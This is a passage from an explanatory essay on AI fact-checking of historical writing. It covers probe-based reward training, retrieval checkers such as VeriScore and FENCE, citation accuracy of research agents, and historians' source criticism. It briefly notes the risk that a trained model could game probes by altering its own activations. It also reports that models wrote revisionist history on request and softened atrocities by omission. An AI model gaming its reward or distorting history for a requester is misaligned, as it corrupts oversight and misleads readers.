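Correcting errors was much harder than finding them. Before any further training, the researchers told Gemma that a grader had flagged an unsupported claim and let it maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemma tried to correct 48% of the claims, but only 15% of the graded corrections succeeded. It retracted 13% of the claims, and 69% of those retractions succeeded. When the model has guessed a fact, such as the founder's name, it has no right answer to substitute.

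### Training on the probes' scores

Goodfire then used the probes as a source of reward in reinforcement learning:

1. The model in training, called the student, writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads these answers, and the probes use the copy's activations to flag doubtful claims.
3. For each flagged claim, the system generates 32 possible corrections or retractions.
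4. The correction or retraction probe scores each one, again using the frozen copy. The copy also checks that the wording is readable and specific.
5. Training makes the responses with high scores more likely.

The probes read activations from a frozen copy. If they had read the student's own activations, the student might have learned to change those without improving its text.

After 360 training steps, Goodfire tested the system on 999 held-out prompts and reported 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure covers the whole system, which flags a claim, generates 32 responses, inserts the best one into the answer, and lets the model continue from there. The trained model alone produced 10% fewer hallucinations. Inserting the responses added 35 percentage points because the model then made fewer errors in the rest of the answer, and the corrections and retractions added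 another 13. The trained model alone didn't improve by saying less, since it made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6).

With the same probes and inserted responses but no reinforcement learning, the original Gemma produced about 31% fewer hallucinations, more than half of the full reduction.

The 58% also includes retracted claims as removed hallucinations, although the false statement stays in the text before the retraction. Of the hallucinations the probes caught, the trained model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. When the probes flagged a true claim by mistake, which happened about once per answer, the model almost never defended it. Goodfire's calculation deducts these cases. Some retractions also went too far. In one answer, the model invented the parties to *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case about taxes, then retracted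 the claim by suggesting that the case didn't exist.

The study gives good evidence that a model's activations contain information that its written verdicts don't. When the probes chose among 256 responses from the untrained Gemma, the chosen response resolved about 34% of the hallucinations the probes had caught, compared with about 22% when Gemma chose by rating the responses in writing. A critic built from the same model could therefore do better with a probe than with instructions alone.

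The probes are also cheap to run. Goodfire estimates that scoring responses for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, compared with $344,064 in search fees if Gemini had checked every response on the web. The $3,818 excludes labelling the claims and responses, which would have cost roughly $58,000 at the same price per search, assuming one paid search per request. That is a lot for a local history society, but a developer would pay it once and could then use the probes on any number of answers.

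### What the 58% means for history

The 999 test prompts covered biography, law, medicine and citations in almost equal numbers, but none covered history, so the study gives no result for it. Biography is probably the closest of the four to history. The training data did include about 1,600 history prompts, so the omission doesn't suggest that the method fails there. The training data also covered all four test subjects, so the test doesn't show how the probes would do on a subject they weren't trained on.

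Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results using web search and the same instructions used to produce the training labels. The researchers ran their own searches to check more than 500 random examples, but their account of these checks doesn't give a rate of disagreement. If Gemini tends to make a certain mistake, the probes could have learned it, and the final test would not have revealed it.

For the town history, this matters most for the founding year. If dozens of web pages repeat the misprinted 1834, Gemini would probably mark it as supported, and a probe trained on such labels learns to accept widely copied errors. If no web page names the founder, Gemini might mark his name as having too little information to check, and Goodfire didn't count such claims as hallucinations.

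## Checking claims against retrieved documents

All the checks so far rely on what a model learned in training, so the invented town's misprinted founding year, 1834, could pass them all. Retrieval lets a critic compare the claim with external documents. The argument's fourth premise is that gathering this kind of evidence takes too many resources to be practical.

### From a paragraph to a score

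Most automatic checkers for long answers work in broadly the same way, as *ElementCheck* (2026) notes in comparing several of them. In full, the procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims. "The town dates from 1834 and had 2,400 residents in 1900" becomes two claims.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "It burned in 1871" becomes "The town's mill burned in 1871", with the town's name added.
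3. Write search queries for each claim, such as the town's name with "charter" or "mill fire".
4. Fetch documents and pick out the passages that bear on the claim.
5. Label the claim *supported*, *contradicted* or *not found*.
6. Combine the labels into a score. The usual one is *factual precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

Suppose the town's charter, newspapers, railway ledgers and 1900 census return are online. The five parts of the town history contain six atomic claims, because each of the two population figures is a separate claim.

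| Atomic claim | What the search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The town dates from 1834 | The charter, dated 1843 | Contradicted |
| The founder was the man named in this sample | No document that names a founder | Not found |
| The population in 1900 was 2,400 | A census count of 3,100 | Contradicted |
| The population in 1900 was 3,100 | The same census count | Supported |
| The mill burned in 1871 | A newspaper report of the fire | Supported |
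| The railway made the town prosper | Ledgers in which freight rises after the line opened | Not found |

Two of the six claims have support, so the factual precision is 33%. The labels would be more useful to an editor than this percentage because they show what to correct and what to leave out.

Checking the charter exposes the false founding year because the charter's text doesn't depend on any model's training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a charter gives the right year 98% of the time and each of twenty wrong years 0.1% of the time. A charter dated 1843 is then 980 times as likely if the town was founded in 1843 as if it was founded in 1834 (0.98 / 0.001). A reader who had thought 1834 was 95% likely and 1843 was 5% likely would now think 1843 was about 98% likely.

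Checking six claims takes perhaps a dozen searches, so for a single town history the fourth premise is false wherever a search can find reliable documents. The search's usefulness depends on how reliably a model can carry out the other steps.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Researchers often score long answers with one of three published versions of this procedure. The versions differ in which claims they check and where they look for evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares the three.

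FActScore (2023) splits a biography into atomic facts and checks them against Wikipedia. Its method for extracting claims is specific to biographies. For a small town, Wikipedia may also have only a few lines to check against.

SAFE, from 2024, handles other subjects and searches the web for each fact. It also rewrites vague references such as "he" or "the company" and drops claims irrelevant to the question.

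VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that a document could verify, so it would probably leave out a statement that the town is charming. It reads the surrounding sentences while extracting a claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, it checked each claim against ten web search results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses VeriScore because it extracts more sensible claims and its web search covers more topics than Wikipedia does.

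Precision alone would give a perfect score to an answer that made one safe claim, so VeriScore also measures recall. If S is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims and K is a target number, then

precision = S / T

recall = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose VeriScore left out the railway claim as unverifiable and K was 4. The town history would then have a precision of 2/5, a recall of 2/4 and an F1@K of 0.44. K is usually the median number of claims across the compared models, so it can change when the set of models changes. Amatya and colleagues found that this alone could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

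VeriScore has no relevance check, because its developers thought that SAFE's check removed too many verifiable claims, so true statements about railways in general can raise the score of a town history. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies from each model that wrote at length. Removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. The true drops are probably smaller, because the model that filtered the claims was right about only 55% of those it removed.

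Splitting an answer into claims does not reliably produce the same list each time. Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring twice on the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them.

### How often checkers agree with people

The original tests of these measures used older models, so recent comparisons with human readers are more informative. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's labels. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students and gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled 200 claims from the FActScore data. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared VeriScore with pairs of annotators who had degrees in the relevant field.

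| Checker | Claims | Checker agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 300 claims from long answers | 84% | 78% |
| gpt-5-nano | 200 claims from the FActScore data | 76.5% and 77% | 73% |
| VeriScore | Claims about scientific concepts (958 sampled) | 69% | 72% |

The checkers agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the people disagreed on roughly a quarter of the claims. The 84% figure also measures agreement with the two readers' consensus, which should be more reliable than either reader alone.

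Agreement was weakest in the arts and humanities, the field closest to history. The two annotators gave the same label to 73% of claims, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.06. Two people who each accepted 83% of claims at random would agree on about 72% of them, so these annotators did little better than chance. Part of the difficulty was deciding whether a claim was worth checking at all, an earlier step where kappa was 0.17. The pilot study covered only ten concepts per field, so these values are rough.

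Some disagreement is about how strictly to read a claim rather than about the facts. Experts checking claims in news reports for *NewsBench* (2026) reached only moderate agreement (0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), and most of their differences were over the threshold for calling a claim accurate. A professional fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. The AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of these cases. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Agreement with experts can therefore understate how good a checker is.

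The most useful result for an editor is that VeriScore's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. Among the claims on which Amatya's two annotators agreed, 97% of those VeriScore accepted had support, but only 65% of those it rejected lacked it. If acceptances and rejections were equally common among these claims, an acceptance multiplied the odds that a claim had support by about 17, while a rejection multiplied the odds that it lacked support by only 3.6. An editor could therefore rely fairly heavily on a "supported" verdict but should check a rejected claim before deleting it.

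All of this measures whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Copies of the misprinted directory, for example, would support 1834. In the study of scientific concepts, the annotators mainly used the same web snippets as VeriScore, which the paper acknowledges may have inflated their agreement.

### What a critic does with documents

Even with retrieved documents, the critic has to choose which claims to check, find the relevant passage and judge whether the passage supports the claim.

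Choosing carefully which claims to check reduces the number of searches needed. If the budget allows only a few searches, claims that the model repeats every time are good ones to check, since sampling can't expose errors in them.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that documents make critique more useful. A model wrote an answer, searched Google for evidence about it, and used what it found to criticise and revise the answer, for up to three rounds. The researchers also ran the same critique without the search engine, so the model had to write its own "evidence". The table gives the share of exactly right answers on 500 factual questions from AmbigNQ.

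| Method | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, with step-by-step reasoning | 51.8% | 44.2% |
| Critique without search | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| Critique with search | 62.0% | 50.0% |

These are OpenAI models from early 2023, and newer ones would be more accurate before any critique. The comparison still separates the effect of the documents from the effect of the critique. For ChatGPT on these questions, both the documents and the critique seem to have been necessary, since ChatGPT scored only 52.0% when it searched while writing the answer and did not critique it afterwards. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, searching while writing did almost as well as critique with search (39.1% and 40.3%).

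The search tool in CRITIC returned at most 400 characters from the top web page, which is often too little. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) found that a small model's citations were sound more often when it was given 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400. Longer excerpts could not make up for sources that the search had missed.

Developers can train a model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, built a critic called FENCE from Llama3-8B-chat, a small open model. They started with public data in which people had labelled claims as supported by a document, contradicted by it, or unverified. A larger model wrote a critique explaining each label, and they kept an example only if that model's own verdict matched the human label. They also added documents from a search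 engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, so that the critic would learn to check claims against more than news stories and encyclopedia articles.

The evaluation used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the critic accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A critic that accepted everything would score 50%. Over ten sets of documents and claims, the original Llama model scored 66.4% and FENCE scored 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Training on the human labels alone gave 71.8%, so the critiques and extra documents added almost 3 points. A small trained critic can therefore nearly match a much larger general model at this step, though both still misjudged about a quarter of the claims.

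FENCE also uses the result to decide what to do with a bad claim. It prompts the generator to judge whether the claim is factual, without showing it any documents. If the generator answers "unknown", FENCE removes the claim. Otherwise, the generator corrects it using the critique. In the town history, FENCE would probably remove the founder's name. It would probably also correct the founding year from 1834 to 1843, because the generator is confident in 1834 and the charter gives 1843.

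### More roles or larger models

If a single critic misjudges a quarter of the claims, a developer could use more computation by switching to a larger model, asking the same model several times, or dividing the work among several roles. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared these options with the evidence held fixed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims investigated by fact-checking organisations. For each claim they prepared a packet of usually eight passages, which mixed the human annotators' findings with findings about other claims, and the models could not search for more evidence.

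A judge read the packet and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. In the vote of five, the same judge read the passages in five different orders, and the majority verdict won.

The multi-role procedure, which the researchers call a Tribunal, worked as follows:

1. Two models, the Advocate and the Challenger, separately put forward quotations that support or refute the claim.
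2. Ordinary code checks that each quotation really appears in the packet.
3. Another model, the Auditor, judges what each quotation shows, without knowing which side it was meant to help.
4. Code derives the verdict from the quotations on which the Auditor and the proposer agree. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

The table shows the main results. A "decided" verdict is any verdict except "not enough information".

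| Procedure | Right verdicts, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Share of decided verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| One judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Vote of five, Qwen 3.5 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% |

The smallest judge in the table got more verdicts right than the larger ones, because the larger ones answered "not enough information" so often. One claim said that two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in prison. A passage in the packet described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the human annotators had, while the 27B and Gemma judges answered "not enough information". The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim,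 so the larger models arguably followed it more closely. A historian might well prefer their answer, since the identity of the people involved is often the point in dispute.

The vote of five added 10 right verdicts to the 9B judge's total. Using the Tribunal's verdict whenever it reached one, and the judge's otherwise, added 9 for a similar amount of compute. These gains are small, given that reordering the passages changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims. On its own, the 9B Tribunal did worse than the 9B judge, mainly because it abstained on 132 claims.

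Within the Tribunal, the choice of Auditor mattered most. Two Tribunals with the same Auditor had the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. Using an Auditor from another company didn't make the errors more independent. When the 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims. Most of this overlap probably came from shared caution, since 113 of the Qwen judge's 141 wrong verdicts were "not enough information" when the annotators had reached another verdict. Models that check claims against documents can therefore share errors even if they don't share a false belief about the facts.

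The results show that adding roles or parameters is no substitute for deciding how much support a claim needs. They don't establish that larger models are worse critics in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts with the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine, and switched off their reasoning.

They also suggest that judging a claim takes little compute once the right passages have been found, since the 9B judge took 46 seconds per claim on a single machine. Finding the passages seems harder. In earlier tests with retrieved web pages, the same model got only 50 and 39 verdicts right on two sets of 100 claims, fewer than if it had always answered "refuted". These scores aren't directly comparable with the 62% it scored on the prepared packets, because the mix of claims was different.

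### Where the procedure goes wrong

Splitting a text into claims can remove context needed to check them. "He built the mill" cannot be checked without knowing who "he" is, and a checker that links "he" to the wrong man may verify a fact about someone else. To address this, SAFE rewrites claims, VeriScore uses the surrounding sentences, and the later system VeriFact adds facts from the context to each claim.

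Splitting can also remove the claim that most needs checking. Suppose the history says that the railway arrived in 1868 and the population therefore doubled. If the checker splits this into an arrival date and a population increase, it may find support for both without checking whether the railway caused the increase. The Yellowstone passage that Clayton criticised for its unsupported causal link could pass in this way.

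A model can also take retrieved passages out of context. Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the real evidence for a claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals, leaving only passages written for other claims. One passage said that another statement came from a prank website called React 365. The 9B Tribunal quoted it as evidence that the vegan claim came from a prank website, and returned "refuted". The quotation was genuine, so the code did not reject it. With the real evidence withheld from all 300 claims, the two judges and two Tribunals the researchers tested still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of them. Most of these verdicts matched the official ones, so some leftover passages may have been relevant, or the models may have remembered the answers.

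A badly worded query can return pages that repeat the error. A search for the town's name with "founded in 1834" favours pages that contain 1834, including every copy of the misprint, while a search for "town charter" doesn't assume a year. A critic that uses the first query and reads only the first few results may never see the charter. Models tend to accept what a question assumes. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 1,500 meetings between people whose lifetimes didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Across this and the benchmark's other tasks in which a model should decline, even the best model answered 29% of the time. These models are old, and they were answering questions rather than writing search queries, so the test is only indirect evidence about queries.

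Many checkers treat "not found" as "false". VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one, and FENCE revises unverified claims along with contradicted ones. The effect can be large. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

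The effect on a small town's history could be larger. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 720 were true. If online documents supported only 60% of the true claims and none of the false ones, the score would be 43% instead of 72%. An editor who deleted every unsupported claim would remove all 280 false claims, but also 288 true ones. A separate "not found" label avoids this, because the editor can then correct the claims that documents contradict and mark those without support as unconfirmed. Failing to find a document is even weaker evidence against a claim when few records exist, which is common in local history.

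### Whether citations support the sentence

Several companies now sell research agents, systems that search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two ways a citation can fail. The source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. The second failure is harder to notice because the link works.

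In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models web search and asked them to write cited reports. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. They used a language model for the last two checks. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
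|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For most of these models, citations usually led to a relevant page, but that page supported the sentence only about half the time. The other sentences could still be true, because the judge gave no credit when the page didn't address the claim or the support was uncertain. If a sentence had no citation of its own, the method assigned it the next one in the passage, which the agent may not have meant for that sentence.

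More searching seemed to make citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their sentence fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. The scoring may also contribute, because the judge compared each sentence with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from a charter and a census return could fail against both.

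The figures are quite different on other tests. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks published in 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 test based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tasks and scoring rules differ too much to give a single error rate for research agents, but none of these results justifies trusting a citation without opening it.

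Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors begin in three open-source systems. In these systems, some models search and summarise, others write notes from the summaries, and a main model, the orchestrator, assembles the report. The researchers sampled sentences at each stage and compared them with what the model that wrote them had been given. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

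Models made the fewest errors when they worked on one document at a time. In a system called MS-Agent, under 1% of the sentences in single-document summaries had a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the passages copied from a document lost necessary context, but 62% of the sentences had a mistake when a model summarised all the results of a search together. These rates come from an automatic method that matched human labels on 38 of 50 test sentences, so small differences between them mean little.

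In AI-Q, about 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. In the town history, a citation mistake would be giving the correct founding year, 1843, with a link to an article about the mill fire. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it passages from the sources instead of another model's notes. These changes added 5 percentage points to the share of claims supported by their citations.

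## When the documents are missing, copied or in dispute

Checking the founding year against the charter worked because the charter had survived, someone had put it online, and it gave a definite date. For much of what a town history contains, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold. Historians have always had this problem, and their methods for judging documents, known as *source criticism*, apply equally well to pages that a search engine returns.

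In *Introduction to the Study of History*, an influential manual of these methods, Langlois and Seignobos (1898) write that "Criticism can prove no fact; it only yields probabilities". They require several independent observations before a historian may assert a fact. If only one document reports something, the historian should attribute the claim to that document without asserting it. The historian of a town would then write that a newspaper reported a mill fire in 1871, not that the mill burned. They admit that historians don't keep to this rule, and it would make a short history unreadable. But a critic model can follow it easily by attaching the document to each claim it accepts.

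Philosophers ask a related question about testimony, meaning what people learn from the word of others. They have long debated whether it justifies a belief by itself or only with help from perception, memory and inference, such as the experience that a source has been right before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists history among the subjects people know largely through testimony. An editor who accepts whatever page the search returns is in effect treating testimony as enough by itself. An earlier version of the entry sets aside corroboration by independent speakers to isolate the problem of trusting one speaker. Editors often face that problem when checking facts about a small town, because only one document exists.

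### Four kinds of historical statement

The founding year is a *recorded particular*, a single fact that somebody could write down at the time. A document with a different year counts against it if both refer to the same event. Langlois and Seignobos warn that statements which seem to conflict may concern different moments, and both may be right. In a real town, settlers could have arrived in 1834 and obtained a charter in 1843. In the invented town 1834 is a misprint, but a critic that finds both years should check what "founded" refers to on each page before labelling either year wrong. If the conflict is real, a compromise such as 1838 is worse than either year, since no document supports it.

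If no document names the founder but the town bears a surname, a critic might infer that the surname was his. This is an *inference from traces*. Langlois and Seignobos discuss a similar argument, that Phoenicians must have founded the ancient city of Salamis because its name is Phoenician. The argument relies on the general rule that a city's name is in its founders' language, but that rule has exceptions. Petersburg has a German name, and Syracuse in the United States has a Greek one. Exceptions weaken such an inference, and so do details of the particular case, such as a governor with the same surname who never visited the town. Langlois and Seignobos advise writing out the general rule in full, because a bad rule is then easy to recognise, and never presenting an inference as something found in a document. A developer could include both pieces of advice in a critic's instructions.

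The railway claim is a *causal judgement*, and partly an evaluative one, because "prosper" depends on whose fortunes one counts. The railway may have brought growth, growth may have attracted the railway company, or something else, such as a new sawmill, may have brought both. Ledgers that show freight rising after the line opened fit all three explanations. Evidence that growth began before anyone planned the line, or that similar towns without a railway grew just as much, would count against the claim.

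*Completeness* is a property of the whole account, so a critic can't test it by looking up individual sentences. Langlois and Seignobos point out that a complete history would be unknowable, so leaving things out is not a fault in itself. An omission counts against an account when the missing fact would change what a reader takes from the rest. For example, Buntin noticed that ChatGPT's account of Cassville left out the Confederate government. To find such a gap, a critic has to list the main events in the documents and check which ones the account lacks.

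### Why copies count once

Suppose that a reader gives a claim even odds and then finds three sources, each of them five times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the sources are independent, the ratios multiply:

1 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1

That is a probability of more than 99%. If the sources are three web pages that all copied one county history, the odds are 5 to 1, or about 83%. A faithful copy contains the same sentence whether the county history was right or wrong, so every page after the first has a likelihood ratio of one.

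Langlois and Seignobos say that a hundred copies amount to one observation. They also say that agreement is worth counting because errors tend to diverge while correct observations agree. That reasoning fails when the errors have a common origin, whether the agreement is between documents, samples or models. If two models' answers and a dozen web pages all go back to the misprinted directory, a reader has only one source.

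Usually nobody knows whether the pages are copies, and even a small chance of copying makes a large difference to the odds that a claim is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent source makes the claim 50% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, and that copying is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The table shows the odds that the claim is true after all three pages make it.

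| Chance, before reading them, that the pages share one source | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 125 to 1 |
| 1% | 65 to 1 |
| 10% | 15 to 1 |
| 50% | 6 to 1 |
| 100% | 5 to 1 |

The odds fall so quickly because three independent sources would rarely all make the same false claim (0.1³, or one time in a thousand). When sources agree on a false claim, copying soon becomes the more likely explanation. This supports Langlois and Seignobos's rule, which may seem excessive, that sources should be treated as dependent until there is evidence that they aren't.

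The best sign of copying is too much agreement. Two people who describe an event separately will differ somewhere, so accounts with the same details in the same order probably have one origin. Langlois and Seignobos therefore give more weight to accounts that coincide on a few points and otherwise differ. A settler's letter and a tax roll that both point to 1843, but have nothing else in common, would be better evidence than three pages with the same paragraph about the founding. Software can easily find shared wording, but it may miss a page that a chatbot paraphrased from the county history.

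Sources can also lack independence without any copying, if their writers shared an interest or prejudice. The town's newspaper and the railway company's annual report might both credit the line with the town's growth, but the newspaper and the company would each have had a reason to promote the line.

Real independence between witnesses is valuable even when their claims are surprising. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that an improbable report often makes a witness less credible, but not when it is improbable only because it is specific, as with the winning number in a fair lottery. Similarly, any particular founding year is unlikely in advance, but a clerk is no less believable for writing one down. If a diarist accused the mill's owner of starting the fire, however, a reader might reasonably begin to doubt the diarist. McGrew argues that agreement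 between independent witnesses can restore credibility lost in this way, so a second diary making the same accusation, by someone who had never met the first diarist, would help a great deal.

Having only one source can make a history look better supported than it is. Langlois and Seignobos complained that events known from a single ancient writer seemed more certain than the French Revolution, which hundreds of people described in conflicting ways. An automatic checker could easily make the same mistake. If one county history is the only account of a town online, the checker will find support for any claim taken from that book and nothing that contradicts it. A high score for factual precision then partly reflects the lack of other accounts.

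### Circular citation

In a *circular citation*, a text cites a source that took the claim from that same text. In one well-documented case, someone added a false release year of 1991 to the Wikipedia article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, in 2009, and a BBC article repeated it in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the year was 1989, but the error was hard to remove because the BBC usually counts as a reliable secondary source. Wikipedia returned to 1989 only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, described the case in 2019, and it cited the KSNV article for the date.

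Before the correction, a critic that checked Wikipedia against the BBC would have found two respectable sources in agreement. To discover that they were one source, it would have needed to see that the year appeared on Wikipedia first. Wikipedia's page histories make this possible, but many other websites change their text without a visible record.

Long before the web, a claim could return to the person who made it and look like independent confirmation. While researching *Roots* (1976), Alex Haley told a group of Gambian experts his family's story of an ancestor named Kunta Kinte. Kebba Fofana, a man in the village of Juffure, later told Haley a very similar story, which turned out to be a retelling of what Haley had told the experts.

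Machine-written history could create loops of the same kind. If someone publishes one of the invented town's ten histories on a local website, a web search can then find its made-up founder. A critic that checks a later history against the web might label him "supported", although the only evidence for him is an earlier model's guess.

### When silence is evidence

An *argument from silence* concludes that something didn't happen because no document mentions it. Langlois and Seignobos describe the feeling behind it as "If it were true, we should have heard of it." The argument is reasonable only if it is likely that somebody would have recorded the event, that the record would have survived, and that the search would have found it.

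Write r for the probability that somebody recorded the event if it happened, s for the probability that such a record survived, and f for the probability that the search would find a surviving record. If we ignore false records, a search is certain to find nothing when the event never happened, so

P(nothing found if it happened) / P(nothing found if it did not) = 1 − r × s × f

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the mill burned in 1871. A weekly newspaper would almost certainly have reported the fire (r = 0.95), and every issue survives (s = 1). If an archivist reads the whole year's issues carefully (f = 0.95) and finds no fire, the ratio is about 0.10, and the probability that the mill burned falls to 9%. If a critic instead searches the web, where hardly any of the newspaper is available (f = 0.05), and also finds nothing, the ratio is about 0.95 and the probability falls only to 49%.

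For a town with few digitised records, most failed searches will resemble the critic's. A critic can make its "not found" label more useful by listing what it searched. An editor who learns that the online newspapers begin in 1890 will know to disregard the lack of reports in them about a fire in 1871.

An omission is the strongest evidence when the document was meant to be exhaustive. Langlois and Seignobos give the example of Tacitus, who set out to list the peoples of Germany, so a people's absence from his list is evidence that it didn't exist then. The 1900 census similarly tried to count every resident. If a history says the founder's son lived in the town that year, his absence from the complete return is evidence against the claim, but not proof, since census takers miss people.

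A detailed account can still leave out a major event. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 at length in his letters, but he didn't mention the destruction of Pompeii and Herculaneum. Some things are also more likely to go unrecorded than others. Langlois and Seignobos note that the complaints of the lower classes often weren't recorded, and that later writers took the lack of complaints as a sign of good times. If the mill's owner also owned the town's only newspaper, the lack of complaints about wages in its pages is poor evidence that the railway made everyone prosper.

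### Checking a disputed judgement

A critic with documents can still help assess the railway claim. If the text cites a historian, the critic can check whether the quotation is genuine and whether the surrounding pages qualify it. It can check whether the population doubled before the line opened in 1868, in which case the trains didn't cause the doubling. It can look for evidence that the text leaves out, such as census returns from neighbouring towns. It can also look for rival accounts and report, for example, that another historian credits the sawmill.

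A critic can use these checks to refute one version of the claim or show that it goes beyond its evidence. They can't show how the town would have fared without a railway, because no records of that exist. The nearest substitute is to compare it with other towns, but historians can reasonably disagree about which towns are similar enough. And if the town's merchants grew rich while its carters lost their trade, a critic can't look up whether the town prospered.

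A writer can attribute the judgement to its source. For example, a critic can check the statement "The newspaper credited the railway with the town's growth" against the record. But a writer who attributes everything risks presenting a well-supported account and a baseless one as equal opinions.

### A benchmark on historical revisionism

That danger is much greater where a government or political movement has promoted a false account. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested how models write about 500 such contested events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event they wrote two short reference accounts, a factual one based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one based on a documented distortion.

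A language model then wrote 11 realistic requests about each event, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label, a speech and a fact check. Five small and medium-sized models answered all 5,500 requests. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the factual account. In a second round, the requests pushed for the revisionist version, for example by asking for a post that defends a country against "false accusations". The table gives the share of answers that the judges did not accept as factual.

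| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The figures for neutral requests are more relevant to critique. A model that writes propaganda on request may still be able to identify it as false, so the last column measures compliance more than belief. Its results do suggest, though, that a critic's instructions should not hint at the answer.

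After neutral requests, the models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright. Such endorsements made up 0.8% to 4.2% of the non-factual answers, depending on the model. More often, the answers softened or left out the worst facts, or presented both accounts as equally valid. Omission accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers. In Grok-3-mini, false balance was more common than softening and omission, although Ortu and colleagues conclude that these were the main failure in every model. Checkers that work claim by claim can miss softening and omission, because a text that describes a genocide as population displacement during a conflict may contain no sentence that a document contradicts.

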